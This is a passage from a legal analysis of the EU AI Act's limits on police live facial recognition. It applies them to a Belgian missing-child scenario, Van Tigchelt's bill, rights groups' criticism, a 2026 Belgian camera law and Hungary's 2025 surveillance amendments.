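Suppose a girl disappears in Brussels-Midi station and her father gives the police a photograph. If Belgium has no law permitting live searches for missing persons, the police may not use live biometric identification to find her, however urgent the case. The emergency route lets police act without prior authorisation or registration, but they still need a national law that permits the search.

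If Belgium does have such a law, the police needn't show that somebody abducted her, because searching for a missing person is itself a permitted purpose. They do need an impact assessment, which realistically they must have prepared before that Saturday. They could then load her photograph, connect the station's cameras and start at half past four. They would have to request authorisation as soon as they could, and by half past four on Sunday at the latest. A reasonable request might cover her face, that station and the hours until the last train.

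A watchlist with one name on it produces few errors. At the invented error rate used earlier, one in a million per comparison, scanning 100,000 passengers would produce an average of 0.1 false alerts. If the system raised an alert, an officer would look for the girl. Afterwards the police would notify the two supervisory authorities. If the judge refused authorisation on Sunday morning, the police would have to switch the system off and delete everything it had produced.

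If a witness had seen a man lead her away, the police might want to add his face. Looking for him as a suspect would need its own justification. Kidnapping is in Annex II, but the Belgian law would also have to include it, and the offence would have to carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The authorisation would have to cover him too.

The police might also search the recordings from before half past four. The authorisation requirement in Article 26(10) is worded to cover only suspects and convicted persons, so it would not apply to a search for the girl, even after December 2027. A first attempt to identify the man could also be exempt if the footage showed him taking her.

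Under Parliament's text, the live search would have been illegal. The police could have searched the recordings only if a judge had given permission beforehand and they could connect her disappearance to one of the serious crimes in the treaty. If she had just boarded the wrong train, they could not have used facial recognition to find her.

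## The criticism tested against the law and a Belgian bill

### Verdicts on the final Act

Campaigners complained above all that the Act legitimises practices it claims to ban. AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis by staff of EDRi, Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups, argued that a ban with loopholes can backfire by signalling that some biometric mass surveillance is acceptable. The Ligue is not among its named contributors. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), also written on behalf of the Reclaim Your Face campaign, called the bans "full of holes".

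Amnesty International was harsher in *EU*, its response to the provisional deal of December 2023. It accused the three institutions of having "greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance" in all 27 member states, and cited its research in New York City, Hyderabad and the Occupied Palestinian Territories as proof that no safeguards can prevent the harm. But Article 5 does not apply in any of those places, so the research cannot show how the article's safeguards would work. The Act alone also does not permit any police force to use live identification, because a member state has to pass a law first.

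EDRi accepts this. Its guide explains that police who scan passers-by without such a law will break the Act, and calls that a win. EDRi also welcomes the EU's acceptance in principle that some AI systems must be banned, an idea that industry and conservative lawmakers had resisted. The joint analysis likewise called the partial bans "an important signal".

The Act also prevents governments from relying on EU data protection law for the police to justify live identification, such as live facial recognition. That law, Directive 2016/680, allows police to process biometric data if this is strictly necessary, if a law authorises it and if there are suitable safeguards. Under Recital 38 of the Act, which Van Tigchelt quotes in his bill, police may now use live identification only within the limits of Article 5.

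The political effect is harder to judge. According to EDRi, no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public, and the Act could become a "blueprint" for doing so. Van Tigchelt's bill supports that prediction. He tabled it less than seven months after EDRi's guide appeared, and he writes that it follows the Act's wording as closely as possible.

The joint analysis complained that suspicion of any crime might be enough to justify a search of recorded footage, "a lower threshold" than under existing data protection law. Article 26(10) does cover any criminal offence, but it does not lower the existing threshold, because Recital 94 requires police to keep meeting the conditions of Directive 2016/680. EDRi's guide, by contrast, overstates the restriction when it describes retrospective identification by police as "de-facto banned" until a state has updated its national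 law to meet the Act's conditions. Article 26(10) does not require states to update their law first.

The joint analysis called the national security exemption "blanket" and warned that governments could use it to introduce mass surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards. The exemption covers only systems used exclusively for national security, but the critics pointed out that countries lack clear procedures for checking whether a threat their government invokes is real. An intelligence service would still have to respect the Belgian constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. The Ligue could challenge a law on such surveillance in court, as it did with data retention, but it would find it harder to challenge a system it did not know about.

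Secrecy is also a problem with ordinary police use. Police register their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database and do not have to publish summaries of their fundamental rights impact assessments. The Clearview affair gives this criticism some force in Belgium. The joint analysis went too far in suggesting that public-interest organisations cannot complain to the supervisory authorities. Article 85 gives anyone that right, as EDRi's guide notes, so the Ligue could file a complaint itself, provided it found out about the use.

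EDRi also objected that the Act's definition of publicly accessible spaces excludes borders. At Brussels Airport, the ban would cover the departure hall but not passport control.

### The January 2025 appeal and illegal dumping

On 31 January 2025, two days before the prohibitions began to apply, the Ligue and the Liga called the exceptions "very vague", The Brussels Times reported, and said the exceptions could apply to offences ranging from illegal dumping to belonging to targeted groups. They feared "population tracking" and closer surveillance of groups that the police have historically targeted. With far-right movements on the rise, they also wanted politicians to consider what an authoritarian government could do with the technology.

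The two organisations asked for an outright ban and a parliamentary debate with experts and civil society. The Chamber had already consulted an expert body, the Autorité de protection des données, whose *Avis n° 248/2021 du 17 décembre 2021* (2021) dealt with the proposed three-year moratorium on facial recognition in security cameras. Biometric Update's *EU ban on unacceptable AI comes into force with crucial details unresolved* describes the appeal as part of a wider shift by rights groups towards public opinion and local courts.

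The claim about illegal dumping has a basis in the Act. Annex II lists "environmental crime" without defining it, and the Act relies on each country's own definitions of the offences. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. In Belgium, waste is largely a matter for the regions. When the two organisations made their claim, Flemish environmental law set a maximum of five years in prison for deliberately abandoning waste in breach of the rules. A 2024 EU directive on environmental crime pushes the other regions in the same direction by requiring maximum sentences of at least five years for serious waste offences, such as unlawfully treating more than a negligible quantity of hazardous waste.

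A search that clears the four-year threshold is lawful only if the authority also finds it strictly necessary and weighs the harm that would occur without the system against the consequences for everyone whose rights it affects. If a man left a mattress beside a road in Ghent, scanning everyone at the railway station to find him would almost certainly fail that test, even though his offence may carry a five-year maximum. Police would have a better case if they were looking for the fugitive head of a company that had poured solvents into a river for years. According to Recital 33, live identification will be necessary and proportionate "to highly varying degrees" for the different offences on the list.

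The Ligue and the Liga were therefore right that the exceptions can cover dumping, but the example suggests more everyday use than the Act would allow. A Belgian law could also remove the problem by excluding environmental crime.

The claim about "belonging to targeted groups" has less support. The organisations may have meant the Annex II entry on taking part in a criminal organisation, but that entry applies only if the organisation is involved in one of the other listed offences. The list does not include belonging to an ethnic minority or a protest movement. "Very vague" fairly describes "environmental crime" and perhaps a "foreseeable" terrorist threat, but not the exception for finding specific victims of abduction.

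### What Van Tigchelt's bill would allow

The appeal also criticised a bill that would add one article to the Belgian code of criminal procedure. Paul Van Tigchelt, then the outgoing justice minister and a member of the Flemish liberal party Open VLD, had signed it on 11 December 2024.

Belgium did not need a new law to comply with the Act by 2 February 2025, although Van Tigchelt called for urgent legislation for that purpose and pointed to the high fines for breaking the Act. Recital 37, which he quotes, leaves states free not to allow live identification at all. Police who do not use it cannot break the rules on its use, so legislation was urgent only if the government wanted them to start using it.

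| Point | What the Act says | What the bill says |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purposes | A state may allow all, some or none | All three |
| Offences | A state must specify which ones it allows | Every Annex II offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Use of the system | To confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person | To identify and locate a specifically targeted person |
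| Who authorises | A judicial authority or an independent administrative authority | The public prosecutor (*procureur du Roi*) |
| Duration | No longer than strictly necessary | Up to three months at a time, with no limit on extensions |

The bill has some safeguards. The prosecutor would have to give written permission that states the purpose, names the police officer in charge and specifies the places or events concerned. It would also have to name the people sought or, if their names are unknown, describe them as precisely as possible. Before each extension, the prosecutor would have to check again that the conditions were met. If the police combined live identification with another investigative method, such as a special surveillance technique, they would have to satisfy the rules for both.

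Three months is nevertheless a long time to scan a busy place. If police looked for one suspected drug trafficker for 90 days at the invented station with 100,000 passengers a day, the system would make nine million comparisons. At an error rate of one in a million, it would produce about nine false alerts, which officers could probably handle. But the system would still scan passengers nine million times to find one suspect, and the prosecutor could then extend the search. The requirement of strict necessity ought to prevent such a long search in most cases, although the bill leaves that judgement to the same prosecutor each time.

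The bill also leaves gaps. It requires police to delete the data if the prosecutor refuses an emergency request, but has no rule for the facial data of passers-by after an authorised search. It sets no maximum length for a watchlist. It leaves the government to decide which authorities will receive the notifications, and does not define what they should check. Article 5 requires states to set detailed rules on supervision, but the bill relies mostly on the prosecutor's own "permanent control" over the police.

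Unlike the Ligue, Van Tigchelt considered the Act "rather restrictive" for public authorities, which he attributed to strong pressure from privacy advocates in the European Parliament. He wrote that by staying close to the Act, his bill preserved the balance between fundamental rights and effective investigations. The Council had indeed wanted broader exceptions than it got. But the Act only sets the outer limit of what a state may allow, and the bill covers every purpose and offence the Act permits. It could, for example, have restricted live searches to missing persons and kidnapping victims and still given police a tool for the cases supporters mention most often.

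### Whether a prosecutor may give permission

Belgian prosecutors are magistrates, so the bill appears at first sight to meet Article 5's requirement for a judicial or independent administrative authority. Two lines of case law from the Court of Justice of the European Union support different conclusions on this point.

One concerns the European arrest warrant, which only a judicial authority may issue. In May 2019, in *OG and PI*, the Court ruled that German prosecutors did not qualify because a justice minister could give them instructions in individual cases. That December, it accepted French prosecutors. A prosecutor can therefore be a judicial authority if the government cannot dictate the decision. The Belgian constitution guarantees prosecutors' independence in individual investigations and prosecutions, although the justice minister may order them to prosecute. The bill therefore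 has a reasonable chance of meeting this test.

The other line concerns surveillance and is less favourable. In *Prokuratuur*, an Estonian case decided in March 2021, the Court ruled that a prosecutor's office could not let investigators see records of a person's calls and location if it directed the investigation and might later bring the case to trial. The body that reviews such a request must be a neutral third party, not merely independent of ministers.

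Belgian prosecutors have much the same role as their Estonian colleagues. They lead preliminary investigations, decide whether to bring charges and argue the case in court. Under the bill, a prosecutor who wanted to find a suspect could authorise the search, extend it and supervise the police who carried it out.

Van Tigchelt could reply that neither judgment concerned the AI Act, and that *Prokuratuur* interpreted a law on privacy in electronic communications. The Act's phrase "judicial authority" is also closer to the wording of the arrest warrant cases. But a prosecutor who issues an arrest warrant is dealing with a person already under suspicion, whereas live identification scans thousands of people who are not. That makes it more like the surveillance in *Prokuratuur*, and arguably more intrusive, since that case concerned access to one person's records. The bill would be vulnerable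 in court on this point. Its drafters could avoid the risk by giving the decision to a judge who is not involved in the investigation.

### Belgium since the bill

It is unclear whether the Chamber of Representatives voted on Van Tigchelt's bill. His party, since renamed Anders, is now in opposition, which makes it harder for its members to get bills passed. The Belgian police cannot legally use live identification unless this bill or another law expressly allows it.

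On 3 December 2026 the Chamber adopted a law, proposed by the current interior minister, Bernard Quintin, that gives police easier access to surveillance cameras by letting them watch live when they need to intervene immediately. Aktualności.BE's *Policja z łatwiejszym dostępem do obrazu z kamer na żywo* (2026), which relays a report in La Libre Belgique, adds that officers may also rewind the footage they are watching. Haberler's *Belçika'da polisin kamera yetkisini genişleten tasarı Parlamentoda kabul edildi* (2026) describes this more broadly as a power to examine past recordings. The governing coalition voted for the law, the Socialist PS, the far-left PTB and the Greens voted against, and Anders and the far-right Vlaams Belang abstained.

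Neither report mentions facial recognition. An officer who recognises a wanted man on a screen is not using a biometric system, and a general right to watch live images does not meet the Act's requirement for a specific law on live identification. But the new law makes it easier for police to obtain the images that live facial recognition would need. Rosamunde Van Brakel warned of a similar problem in an opinion piece that VUB republished. She accepted that facial recognition cameras would not run all the time, but said that once national legislation exists, the infrastructure can be installed widely. Belgium could end up with much of the equipment before the debate that she and the Ligue asked for.

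### Hungary's law as a test

The Ligue and the Liga had asked what an authoritarian government might do with facial recognition. Hungary provided a partial answer in March 2025, six weeks after the prohibitions began to apply. *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*, an analysis by Liberties, EDRi and two other organisations, recounts how parliament passed three amendments within 24 hours and without public debate. The amendments, which took effect on 15 April, extended police use of facial recognition from infractions punishable by detention to all infractions, including jaywalking and attending a banned Pride march.

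If the police identify marchers live, the law clearly conflicts with Article 5. Attending a banned march is not an offence in Annex II, and it has nothing to do with missing persons or threats to life. However, the Hungarian system compares still images, for instance from security cameras, with a government database. The four organisations argue that this nevertheless counts as real-time, because police have a direct connection to the system and can run new pictures through it during a demonstration. In their view, a short delay makes no difference if identification is fast enough to affect how people behave at the event.

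That last step goes further than the definition in Article 3, which is based on whether there is a significant delay and does not mention behaviour. The argument is convincing for a marcher whom police identify within minutes, while she is still on the street. It is much weaker if an officer uploads her picture the following week, because that would probably be retrospective identification. Article 5 does not prohibit retrospective identification, and the Act's own rules for it do not apply yet. The organisations also make an argument based on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which does not depend on the delay.

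The distinction between live and recorded footage hardly matters to someone deciding whether to join the march, which supports the campaign's old demand to treat both alike. The case also shows how much depends on enforcement. The Act gave the law's opponents a strong legal argument, but it did not stop the Hungarian parliament from passing the law, and the four organisations had to ask the Commission's AI Office to step in.
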